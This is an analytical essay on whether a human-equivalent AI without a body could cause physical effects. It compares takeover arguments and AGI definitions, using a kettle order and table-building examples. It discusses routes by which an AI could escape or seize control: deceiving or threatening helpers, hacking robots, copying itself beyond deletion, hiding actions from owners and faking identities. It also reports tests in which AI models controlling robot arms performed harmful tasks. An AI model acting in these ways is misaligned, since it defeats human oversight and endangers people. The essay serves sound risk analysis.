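# Could a human-equivalent AI affect the physical world from inside a computer?

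## The objection that an AI has no body

Many people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day cause physical harm on a very large scale, even human extinction. One of the most common objections is that an AI is only a program that has no body and produces only text and data, so it cannot do serious physical harm unless somebody puts it inside a robot. *Memetic Judo #2*, an essay that collects answers to this objection, gives a typical version, in which a strong AI with only internet access has few ways of affecting the real world and cannot threaten humanity as a whole. This version adds that such an AI would probably not turn against people while it depends on them to keep its servers and power supply running.

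The objection is plainly right that a body widens what an AI can do directly. Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World* opens its case for new safety rules by contrasting a chatbot, whose poor answer can mislead its reader, with a machine that can strike a person after misreading their movement. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, likewise warn that general-purpose AI in agile, dexterous robots could add to national security risks. But the objection also makes the stronger claim that an AI without a body can do very little to affect the physical world.

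The objection also assumes that AI is not built into physical machines, which is already untrue in some cases. According to *Open questions in physical AI safety*, foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many different uses) are now part of the control loops of cars, drones, warehouse fleets and humanoid robots. The objection is therefore most interesting when applied to an AI that has only a computer, the case that favours it most.

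Some philosophers make a related but separate claim, that intelligence itself requires a body. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* reports one such argument, that large language models (the programs behind chatbots) will never reach human-level intelligence because they lack physical embodiment. If that is correct, there will never be a bodiless AI equal to a person, and the question of its influence does not arise. The objection about harm accepts that such an AI could exist but denies that it could affect the physical world. Constantin takes a position between the two in *Rethinking AI*, expecting the industry to build fully intelligent minds sooner or later but still thinking that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

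### From output to physical effect

Apart from using electricity and warming the room, a computation does nothing to its surroundings until its output, such as a paragraph, a number or a command, reaches something else. The output travels through a *channel*, which is any route by which a computer's output reaches the world, such as a screen that someone reads, a network connection, a payment or a machine command. It then reaches a person who acts on it or an *actuator*, which is a device that turns a signal into physical change, such as a motor, a valve, a printer or a robot arm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, includes this possibility in its definition of an AI system, which says that the system's outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments".

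A harmless example is a woman ordering a kettle from an online shop. Her browser sends the shop's server a short message with an item number, a quantity, a delivery address and her card details. That message is all she contributes. A second message goes to the card company, whose software checks the account and approves the payment. So far, only electrical signals have moved. Then a screen in a warehouse displays the order, a worker takes a kettle off a shelf, and a printer produces a label. A driver reads the label and carries the box to her door.

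She has moved about a kilogram of metal and plastic across the country without touching it. This is an example of *remote influence*, which means causing physical effects while acting only through a computer. The warehouse worker and the driver did the physical work as *intermediaries*, people who carry out physical steps at the request of someone who is not present. Neither of them met her or had much reason to ask who or what had sent the order. *Memetic Judo #2* similarly notes that purchases in general usually happen online and often require neither physical presence nor reliable proof of it.

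The shop did, however, need her to have an account, a working card and an address, and it needed the card company to vouch for the payment. These are part of her *standing*, the legal and social position (identity, accounts, contracts, reputation) that lets a person act through institutions. Buying a kettle takes very little standing, but leasing the warehouse would take a legal identity, a signature on a contract and probably a credit history. How far the kettle case extends depends heavily on whether an AI could borrow standing from a person, fake it or manage without it.

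An online order can also fail because the card company declines the payment, the shop has sold out, or the driver can't find the house. More importantly, the order works because someone had already built the shop, stocked the shelves and hired the driver. An AI can order whatever somebody already sells and delivers, but it would need further help to get something that no supplier offers.

An AI can control some machines directly, without an intermediary. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes tests from September 2026 in which the company Robocurve connected two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to a pair of robot arms with a list price of $2,999 each. The models received camera images and returned arm positions as tool calls, which are structured commands that other software executes. A safe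 robot ought to refuse the tasks, which included putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Fable completed 34 of the 80 trials it attempted, and Astra completed 60 of 97. Connecting a language model to a motor is thus simple and fairly cheap, although the resulting movements often failed.

An AI can also affect the world through people who read its text. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a model which only produces text has fewer direct means of action than one with tools, but may still have substantial influence if people or software act on its output. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, gives an example in which text from a language model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. This is evidence that text can draw a crowd, but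 poor evidence that an AI could direct one, since according to the page the model was not trying to bring anybody anywhere.

### The system at the keyboard

If a program takes the woman's place at the desk, what it can do depends first on what kind of program it is. Writers on AI risk have very different kinds in mind.

A chatbot that answers "which kettle should I buy?" with a list of shops leaves the buying to the person who asked. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or email. Told to get a kettle to the house by Friday, an agent would compare the shops, fill in the order form and reply to the courier's email about a missing flat number. The same model can be used in either way, so Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, including the surrounding software and the permissions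 its operators grant, rather than a fixed attribute of the model. They also caution that the tool-use experiments they cite, in which models chose actions or called other software, show particular abilities under test conditions and do not establish that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure.

An *isolated system* is at the opposite extreme from a well-equipped agent. It is a computer with no network connection, whose output affects the world only through the people who operate it. For example, a computer in a locked laboratory might generate recipes for new alloys. It cannot order the metals or heat the furnace, but if a metallurgist reads a recipe and casts the alloy, the output has had a physical effect. Isolation removes most of the ways a system can affect the world, but the operators could remove this last one only by not using the output, and then they would have little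 reason to run the system.

An AI can be human-equivalent without having a body, because a *human-equivalent AI* is one that performs at least as well as a person on a stated set of tasks. A system that keeps accounts as well as a professional bookkeeper is human-equivalent at bookkeeping, even if it cannot clear a blocked drain. The definition depends on which tasks are chosen and on the *reference person*, the human with whom the AI is compared, who could be an average adult, a professional or the best expert alive. *Memetic Judo #2* imagines an AI with at least expert ability in writing, programming, law, medicine, politics and most other skills that do not require physical manipulation. This AI can also process data at superhuman speed and quickly make copies of itself. The essay's comparison therefore leaves out manual skill, which suits a system without hands, but includes advantages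 that no individual expert has.

*Superintelligence* means a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Memetic Judo #2* deliberately does not assume superintelligence, on the grounds that many readers would reject the premise and the argument with it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* relies on it in places, for instance when it suggests that a superintelligent AI might need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. That suggestion does not carry over to an AI on the level of a competent office worker, which might not know what to ask the assistants to do.

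### Four separate questions

Arguments about AI and physical harm often mix four questions: whether an AI could affect the physical world at all, how much it could affect it, whether it would want to do harm, and whether people could stop it. In a few lines, an essay from the investment firm a16z says that AI is a computer program that takes input and generates output, that people own and control it, and that it will not spring to life and decide to murder anyone. The first claim is about what AI is and does, the second is about whether people could stop it, and the third is about motive. A reader could accept the claim about motive and still want to know what the output could do if something went wrong. The version of the objection in *Memetic Judo #2* also shifts between questions, starting with the limits of a system without a body and ending with a prediction about motive, that an AI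 which needs human technicians would choose not to harm them.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes working through extinction scenarios with an engineer and a mathematician. The team asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. They concluded that it would need to do four things: have extinction as an objective; gain control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals; persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough; and keep operating after the people who support it were gone. Control of physical systems and human help correspond closely to actuators and intermediaries, and the team counted both as necessary. But they considered only the death of every human being and excluded even the collapse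 of society, so their list gives little guidance on what an AI would need in order to do harm on a smaller scale.

The question of how much has no agreed unit. Sienicki and Sienicki write the effective power of an AI system as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η),

where c stands for its cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for the authority that people have delegated to it, k for its coordination and coupling with other systems and organisations, and η for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. They give F no particular form and attach no numbers, so the expression works as a checklist and not as a measure. As a checklist it is still useful, because intelligence is only one of the entries. Two systems with equal test scores could differ enormously in what they can bring about, if one of them has a bank account and the other has a single bored operator.

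Discussions of whether people could stop an AI usually focus on the off switch. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching a system off is often a practical and effective safeguard, but they argue that it depends on people recognising the dangerous activity in time, tracing it to components they can reach, and interrupting it without creating a worse hazard. Switching the system off also doesn't reverse what others have already done in response to its outputs, such as sending out a delivery van. The length of the path from output to effect therefore also has some effect on control, but a full answer would have to cover monitoring, legal authority and backup systems, none of which depends on whether the AI has a body.

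The objection that an AI has no body depends on whether an AI could affect the physical world, and how much. Three positions on this question recur in the debate.

Some people argue that an AI equal to a person could by definition affect the physical world, because people do so through computers every day. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* states that an AI with internet access could do anything that a remote worker or hacker could do. Others think the answer depends on how "human-equivalent" is defined, including which tasks the AI must match and which person it is compared with. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, reports that some people regard embodiment as a prerequisite of general AI. A third view is that intelligence has little power without physical means. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued, in an article summarised in Electronic Design's *Robots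 will not achieve world domination* (2014), that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and that power comes from relationships more than from intelligence.

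## The view that equivalence guarantees influence

People who think that an AI equal to a person could by definition affect the physical world usually give their argument in a sentence or two. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who has only a networked computer can bring about a certain set of physical effects.
2. A human-equivalent AI can do whatever that person can do in the same position.
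3. So a human-equivalent AI in that position can bring about those effects.

For example, the woman in the previous section can get a kettle delivered without leaving her desk. If a program can do everything she does at the keyboard at least as well, and can use her card and address, it can get one delivered too. The shop's server receives the same message either way, and the warehouse worker sees the same order.

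A compact form makes the conditions easier to see. Let the *interface*, i, be the set of channels open to whoever is at the computer, and let r be the resources they start with, including money, time and standing. Write H(i, r) for all the physical effects that the reference person could bring about through that interface with those resources, and A(i, r) for all those that the AI could bring about. Then

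A(i, r) ⊇ H(i, r),

which means that every effect open to the person is also open to the AI. This holds on two conditions. The equivalence has to cover the tasks that the person performs through i, and both i and r have to be the same for the person and the AI. A program that matches the woman at bookkeeping but gets lost in order forms fails the first condition. A program that matches her at everything but has no card fails the second.

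The relation sets only a minimum, since the AI may be able to do things that the person cannot. Having more channels or money than the person doesn't reduce what the AI can do, because it could leave the extra unused. So the AI's position only has to be at least as good as the person's.

### The definition and the empirical claim

Step 2 is true by definition. If the stated tasks include everything the reference person does through the interface, a system that failed where the person succeeded would not be human-equivalent. No experiment could refute this, but for the same reason we can't use it to learn whether a particular AI is human-equivalent, which has to be established separately.

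The AI also has to match the person on each task, not just on average. Suppose a project requires ten steps in a row, and a person succeeds at each step 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, she finishes the project about 35% of the time. An AI that succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the steps and 10% of the time at the other has a very slightly higher average, but it finishes the project only about 9% of the time. An AI could therefore equal a person's average test score and still be much worse at finishing projects.

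Step 1 is an empirical claim that might have been false. In 1975 a person with only a computer terminal could have used it to move very few objects, since hardly any shops or factories took orders over a network. A program equal to that person would have been just as limited. People have since connected much of the economy to computers, which makes the argument stronger regardless of how intelligent the program is. The argument would become weaker if, say, banks and suppliers again insisted on meeting their customers.

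The phrase "a person who has only a networked computer" is also misleading, because most people who fit it do so only for a few hours. The woman with the kettle may have opened her bank account by showing a passport at a counter, and she has an address because she lives in a house. She did these things with her body before she sat down at the computer, and the results are part of r. An AI doesn't have this history. To make the comparison fair, we must either give the AI equivalent resources or imagine a person who never had them.

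*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes such people. It asks whether we should worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet tried to take down our civilisation using only the internet. Karnofsky is interested in the size of that population, but a single member of it is also a better reference person for an AI than the woman with the kettle. This person has normal human abilities and an internet connection, but has no address on Earth and cannot walk into a bank. It is harder to say how much they could get done than how much a remote worker in Leeds could, and the answer depends heavily on whether people on Earth would lend them an account or sign things for them.

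The argument still somewhat weakens the objection that an AI has no body. People who make this objection presumably agree that remote workers get physical things done. While working, those workers use their bodies only to type, click and perhaps talk, which software can also do. The objectors therefore have to explain why lacking a body would matter. They might argue that remote workers rely on standing their bodies helped them acquire, or that remote work never achieves very much. Both replies are reasonable, but they go beyond the simple claim that a program cannot affect anything because it is only a program.

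### How its defenders put it

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states this view most directly. It says that an AI that can use the internet directly could do anything a remote worker or hacker could do. Taken literally, this is too strong. An agent that forgets what it is buying halfway through an order cannot do what a competent remote worker does, even with internet access. The claim holds only if the AI is at least as good as the worker or hacker, which Yudkowsky and Soares presumably assume, since their book is about very capable systems.

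The remote worker and the hacker are also very different reference persons, because the worker normally uses access an employer has granted, while the hacker gains access nobody granted. So r has to mean the resources a person starts with. If someone can turn a laptop and a lot of skill into control of other people's machines, whatever they could do with those machines belongs in H(i, r). But few adults could do this, so an AI equal to an average office worker would get the office worker's set of effects and would have to equal a skilled hacker to get the hacker's.

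*How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* makes a weaker claim about an AI that cannot use the internet directly. It says that such an AI is not really trapped on its owner's servers as long as it can interact with users, because it could get help from them by payment, threats, deception or simply asking. It compares the AI with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison shows that a narrow interface can be enough for someone who already has an organisation and a reputation, as the crime bosses did before they went to prison. It is less useful for an AI that is starting from nothing.

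Karl von Wendt's version, which *Memetic Judo #2* quotes as a shortcut, is a reductio that compares the AI with a dictator. He argues that if an artificial general intelligence could not significantly change the world without a body, then neither could a human dictator, because he could not invade another country on his own. The objection he is answering seems to assume that whoever causes a large physical effect must do much of the physical work. That assumption is false, because dictators have caused some of the largest physical effects in history while doing almost none of the physical work themselves.

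I think the comparison refutes that assumption completely, but it doesn't show that an AI could do what a dictator does. A dictator invades a country by giving orders to an army that already exists and is used to obeying him. In the compact form, his interface is unremarkable and might be a telephone, but his r is enormous. An equally clever person given the same telephone would not start a war, because no army would be used to obeying them.

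A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an essay about what would stop such a system from taking over the world, makes a similar point about Vladimir Putin. The commenter says they certainly could not repeat Putin's rise if they were put into a simulation as him at thirty, with everything he had at the time, and that Putin himself might manage it only once in a hundred runs. Matching a dictator's ability is therefore quite different from having his position, which came partly from luck.

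Cold Takes treats the equivalence most carefully, by stating it as an assumption. The post imagines a single AI system that can do more or less the same intellectual tasks as a human. It has no human body but "can do anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". This is step 2 with the tasks already chosen to fit the interface, which rules out the objection that the AI might be human-equivalent at the wrong things. But Karnofsky's assumption leaves open whether real systems will have this profile.

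By contrast, *How dangerous is human-level AI?* uses "human-level" to mean roughly equal to a human at understanding how the world works and thinking up plans. It says an advanced system will probably be far better than people at some tasks and perhaps worse at others. An AI could meet this definition and still be bad at carrying out its plans, for instance because it kept failing to book the lorry online. Step 2 therefore does not automatically follow under this definition.

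### Versions that need more than equivalence

Several of these writers also make claims that require more than a human-equivalent AI. Cold Takes separates the two kinds of claim. In what it calls the standard argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers", such as the ability to manipulate people or hack into software on a scale no human could match. Cold Takes then argues that the danger does not rely on such powers, because AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people. This argument depends on how many copies could run at once.

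A superintelligence would be at least human-equivalent at everything done through a computer, so the compact form applies to it as well. It could do what a remote worker could do in the same position. But most of the effects that make superintelligence frightening are beyond any remote worker and need a separate argument, as with the biology-laboratory suggestion in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*

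Its claims about robots are more mixed. It argues that software holds back today's robots more than hardware does, and that a "sufficiently smart" AI could readily take control of robots by hacking or by manipulating people. It does not specify how smart is sufficient, so a reader cannot tell whether a human-equivalent AI would qualify. But it also suggests that AI companies might put their systems in charge of fleets of robots. This would require no special intelligence from the AI, since the company would be adding actuators to its interface, and an AI no smarter than a warehouse manager could then move large quantities of goods.

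The AI in *Memetic Judo #2* is somewhere between the two. Its superhuman speed and its ability to run on any sufficiently powerful hardware are also extra premises, although they are less controversial than superintelligence. Speed helps only with the part of the job done on the computer. If the woman takes ten minutes to order her kettle and the shop takes two days to deliver it, a program that orders it a hundred times faster gets the kettle less than ten minutes sooner. A project that is almost entirely writing software would gain far more.

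Both *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* and *Memetic Judo #2* suggest that people who make the objection lack imagination. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such people don't imagine the AI being even as resourceful as they would be in its place. This is probably true of some of them. But thinking of a route is fairly weak evidence that it would work. As *How dangerous is human-level AI?* notes, people can typically envision many more futures than they could bring about. Someone can imagine running every business in the world but will probably run very few. The essay makes this point about AIs, predicting that they will think of taking over the world long before they could do it, but the point applies equally to people who list things an AI might do.

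### From "could" to "would"

The compact form compares sets of possible effects and leaves out how likely each one is. H(i, r) includes things a person would achieve on the first attempt, such as buying a kettle, and things she might achieve once in ten thousand attempts, such as building a very large company from a spare room. An equally capable AI has the same poor odds of building the company.

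In another remark in the comments on *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, the commenter imagines an AI trying to take over the world that faces a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping it, and adds that if someone built a thousand such AIs, maybe one would succeed. If the obstacles are independent, a single attempt succeeds about once in 23,000 times, and a thousand separate attempts have only about a 4% chance of producing at least one success. The figures are invented, and a capable planner would try to avoid obstacles. Still, they illustrate how something a person could do in principle might almost never happen.

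Equivalence is a claim about performance, so it also doesn't imply a motive, and writers who want one have to add it. *Memetic Judo #2* gives its AI an unknown goal that most people would resist if they discovered it, and Cold Takes asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans consistently design AI systems that try to overthrow them. Both assumptions are legitimate ways to isolate the question of what an AI could do, as long as nobody later treats them as findings.

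*How dangerous is human-level AI?* discusses motive in more detail, asking why people don't take over the world and whether each reason would apply to an AI. Many people don't want to because they value other people having a say. Others would find it exhausting or fear prison. An AI could match a person at every task on a computer without sharing any of these reasons. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect an AI to find ambition tiring unless somebody designed it that way.

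But the essay doesn't conclude that the AI would make the attempt. A strange goal and few scruples aren't enough to make an attempt worthwhile. The essay's example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and knows that its engineers will shut it down at the end of the year. If a takeover would probably fail, the AI might do best by its own standards to spend the year running its one factory and making 100,000 paperclips.

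The argument doesn't show how large the effects could be either. Having a kettle delivered is a physical effect, so step 1 is true even if a person with a computer can never do anything larger. An AI that is only human-equivalent also has human limits. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that people who tried their hardest to take over the world might only become chief executives, billionaires or world leaders. It predicts that a human-level AI with internet access could start an online business as easily as anyone else, but would have trouble earning more than average from it. If one such AI exists, others probably do too, and they would already be competing for the new opportunities.

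An AI has some advantages that could give it more influence than one person, especially the ability to copy itself. But copying a program doesn't copy its money, so a thousand copies sharing one bank account are not in the same position as a thousand people with an account each. Concluding that an AI would have much more influence than one person requires further premises about the number of copies, their money and their coordination.

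Finally, the argument depends on the interface. If i is empty, then H(i, r) is practically empty too, and the argument guarantees the AI no influence. The relation between the two sets still holds, but it is uninformative. This matters in practice because the people who run an AI system usually decide what it can connect to, and they can often change those connections later. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* argues that the danger from a human-level AI depends greatly on its circumstances, and that a small change could separate a system that cannot escape from one that already has. The essay adds that for a while, people can defeat the AI simply by deleting its files, but that defeating it becomes much harder once it can copy itself elsewhere.

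Even an isolated system has a limited interface with the world, since its operators read its output. It should be compared to a person in a locked room who can only pass notes under the door, rather than to a remote worker. What that person can achieve depends mainly on who picks up the notes and whether they do as she asks.

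## The view that the answer depends on the definition

The person who passes notes under the door may be as clever as the remote worker. A definition of human-equivalent AI that mentions only cleverness therefore fits an AI in either position and leaves open how much the AI could do. Some people conclude that nobody can say whether such an AI could affect the physical world until somebody specifies what it must match humans in.

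*Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, gives an example of a question whose answer depends on how a word is used. Most people say that aeroplanes fly but that submarines don't swim, although the Russian equivalent of "swim" does apply to ships. Neither answer matters to the engineers who build aeroplanes and submarines.

The answer to the question about AI depends partly on the definition of "human-equivalent". The definition decides whether the sentence "an AI equal to a person could do that too" is true. It doesn't change what a given system can do, since calling a program human-equivalent doesn't give it a bank account, for example. Two people could therefore disagree about the sentence while agreeing on every fact about every existing system.

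### What the definitions include

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. He liked that the game separated physical from intellectual abilities. It doesn't penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for being slower than an aeroplane. The players may boast about their strength, but the judge cannot ask them to demonstrate it.

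Later in the paper Turing imagines teaching a machine as one would teach a child. The machine would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes either. This doesn't worry him much, because Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, showed that education only requires some form of two-way communication. He adds that the orders a machine without limbs can obey are bound to be "of a rather intellectual character", such as doing its homework.

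Turing was writing there about orders that the machine carries out by itself, at a time when it had no way to contact a shop. His remark therefore differs from the objection that an AI has no body, although it sounds similar. A machine with access to a coal merchant's website could have a sack of coal delivered, but someone would still have to carry it inside.

AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from a project that studies the future of AI, first describes human-level AI much more broadly, as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. It notes that this leaves unclear whether a system would count if it imitated a person for ten billion dollars a year, or whether machines would count if they replaced every hairdresser with cheaper but slightly worse haircuts.

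The page also gives a stricter definition from surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022, in which "high-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The experts were told to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Many other definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's, leave out physical work. In *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI" scheme, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine earlier definitions and found that most focus on non-physical tasks. One exception is by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose five tests of AGI include working as a competent cook in any kitchen.

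"Levels of AGI" proposes a scheme in which a "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The comparison includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so the AI's written English is measured against that of fluent English speakers. Physical abilities would make a system more general, but the scheme doesn't require them.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score an AI on ten equally weighted components, such as reasoning, memory and vision, and leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". They took the components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of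 test results. But that theory also includes the abilities people use to handle things. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from one version of it, including touch, the sense of bodily movement, and physical coordination.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that defined AGI in terms of work, as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

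Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", including internet access and control of a mouse and keyboard. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It can also work on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.

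| Definition | Physical tasks | Reference person | Cost | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | None | A person answering the same judge | Unstated | Typed messages to one judge |
| "Human-level AI", AI Impacts | Approximately all, though people often use the term more narrowly | A human, otherwise unspecified | Either any cost or a human's cost | Unstated |
| "High-level machine intelligence", AI Impacts | All | Human workers | Lower than the workers' | Unstated |
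| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Optional | The median adult with the relevant skill | Unstated | A separate choice for designers and users |
| "AGI", Hendrycks and colleagues | None | A well-educated adult | Unstated | Unstated, apart from a test of moving a mouse pointer |
| "AGI", Forecasting Research Institute | None | A 90th-percentile professional in each mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times that of human labour | Unstated, but the system must be commercially available |
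| "Powerful AI", Amodei | Only through existing equipment | The most capable humans | Unstated | Everything a person working virtually has |

### The argument under each definition

A high-level machine intelligence could certainly change the physical world, because by definition it can do unaided whatever human workers do, including laying bricks and cutting hair. Laying bricks requires something that works like an arm, so the definition already includes the body that the objectors say is missing. We therefore can't infer anything from this about a program that has only a computer. The same is true of "Replacement AI", a separate term that Hendrycks and colleagues use for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people.

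Amodei's definition of powerful AI covers the disputed case, because the AI it describes has no body. But the definition also lists ordering materials and giving directions to people among the things the AI does better than the most capable humans, so a program that couldn't order timber would not be powerful AI. Someone who doubts that a program could get hold of timber can accept the definition and instead doubt that anything will ever meet it.

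Amodei imagines millions of copies of powerful AI working together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He calls their lack of a body the best possible counterargument to his claim that they could take over the world, but replies that they could take control of existing robotic infrastructure, such as self-driving cars, or build their own robots. He adds that people already do many things on behalf of others they have never met in person.

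The last point applies to any remote worker, but the one about cars doesn't follow from the definition alone. Being able to operate a car through a computer doesn't give an AI access to somebody else's car. Amodei presumably thinks AIs this capable would get access by breaking in or persuading someone to give it to them, which an AI merely equal to a person might not manage.

Playing Turing's imitation game well guarantees only that a machine can do whatever a person could do by typing to a suspicious judge for a few minutes. The machine might persuade the judge to do something afterwards, as a letter also might.

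The definitions that cover only cognitive skill need a further premise that the AI would have connections and resources at least as good as the person's. This depends on what owners, banks and website operators decide, so no test of the AI's intelligence can settle it. Morris and colleagues leave such matters out of their definition and rate a system by what it could do, because requiring deployment would bring in legal and social hurdles unrelated to its abilities. They treat autonomy as a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts by itself. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose the level.

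Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leaves a larger gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, points out that this one excludes autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. An AI might therefore score 100% by solving every problem it was given, without ever pursuing a project.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI separately from AI that can produce pandemic pathogens, AI that can carry out cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, and AI that can acquire resources and operate indefinitely. They do not suggest that AGI would automatically be powerful, and they say that some strategically relevant kinds of AI can arrive before or after it. If matching a well-educated adult, their standard for AGI, were enough for all of these abilities, none of them could arrive after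 AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition comes closest to supplying the missing premise. Purchasing managers and logistics planners work mainly at desks, so an AI that outperformed the best of them would be very good at getting goods moved. It would also be sold to customers, who would presumably connect it to some of their own accounts. But under the definition, the AI can fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and for a purchasing manager that tenth might include signing the contracts. It is also unclear how to score an AI on signing a contract, since the difficulty is who has the authority to sign.

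This definition is so demanding that forecasts based on it are easy to misread. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, with 2050 as the median year if they ever do. To compare forecasters, the forecasting company FutureSearch uses a looser definition, that most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans. It admits that it is a bit of a stretch to say that some of the forecasters use this definition. A forecast under either definition doesn't predict when an AI could first get a piece of furniture made, which requires much less than outdoing people at most desk work.

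### Skill and standing

The premise about access is easier to assess if we separate skill, meaning the ability to perform a task well, from standing. The standing of a person at a keyboard includes an identity, a bank account, the legal capacity to make contracts that a court will enforce, and a reputation, even if it consists only of several years of paid bills. She can also go to a branch if the bank's website locks her out, or turn up at the depot with her driving licence if it won't release a parcel. Remote work goes smoothly partly because remote workers can deal with such problems in person.

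Legal systems generally do not treat an AI as a person who can own money or sign a lease, however skilful it is. Even an AI with expert knowledge of contract law could be unable to become a tenant.

Turing made a similar point in 1950. He thought that even if clever engineering made up for the machine's missing legs and eyes, one could not send it to school "without the other children making excessive fun of it". This obstacle comes from how other people would treat the machine, so making it more intelligent would not necessarily remove it.

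Several later definitions deliberately set such obstacles aside, as the surveys that AI Impacts describes did with their instruction about juries. The page also argues that a definition shouldn't require AI to win over the few customers who insist on human waiters, because they would make little difference. Ignoring such obstacles is sensible for measuring ability, and probably also for predicting how AI will affect waiters' jobs. It is less sensible for estimating remote influence, because one bank that insists on human customers can stop a project that depends on it.

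A test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, which Morris and colleagues include among their nine accounts, supplies more resources. It gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn the money into $1 million, but doesn't specify whose bank account holds the money or who signs for the stock. If the person running the test provides the account and signs for the stock, the AI is relying on that person's standing.

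People who think equivalence is enough can reply that humans also routinely act on someone else's legal standing. A purchasing clerk spends her employer's money, and her signature commits the company rather than herself. If she leaves, her replacement can place the same orders the next day. A company that gives an AI agent an email address, a payment card and permission to place orders has put it in much the same position. The supplier's contract is with the company, and the supplier may not care who typed the order. Individual owners and willing helpers could give an AI similar access on a smaller scale.

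I find this reply convincing for anything the lender approves of, but the lender can read the bank statement and cancel the card. To do something its owner would object to, an AI would have to hide it, find another helper or fake an identity. People can commit fraud too, so a broad enough definition of human equivalence would include that ability. However, most of the definitions above compare the AI with people who are good at reasoning or at their jobs, and few accountants, for example, could keep up a false identity for a year.

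Because the AI would need money, its running cost also matters. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can reproduce a human at any cost from AI that can replace a human and costs no more than one. It suggests that the first meaning matters for questions such as whether an AI would acquire resources illicitly, and the second for its effects on jobs. An AI that cost ten billion dollars a year to run might do everything a purchasing clerk does, but it could hardly support itself on a clerk's pay. It would depend on a very rich owner, who would therefore have a good deal of control over it.

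*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argues that it does. As Johnson reports in an article for the University of California, they answer the objection that AI has no body with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking could barely move and spoke through a computer, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. The example is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require a capable body. It is weaker evidence that intelligence is enough for influence, because Hawking was also a world-famous professor with a salary and people around him who were willing to help.

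### Having a table built from a desk

Suppose the woman who ordered the kettle now wants a dining table built to her own design. She rents a workshop for two weeks and pays a joiner to build it there, all from her computer. The table below shows what each step requires and where an AI with the same skills but no standing or money of its own would get stuck.

| Step | What it needs | The equally skilled AI |
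|---|---|---|
| Draw the design and list the parts | Skill | Succeeds |
| Compare workshops for rent | Skill | Succeeds |
| Register with the booking site | Standing (a phone number, perhaps an identity document) | May stall at the identity check |
| Sign the rental agreement | Standing (legal capacity, perhaps insurance) | Stalls |
| Pay the deposit and the rent | Money, and the standing to hold an account | Stalls |
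| Find a joiner and agree a price | Skill, and some standing | Writes a good brief, but may stall if the joiner wants a reference |
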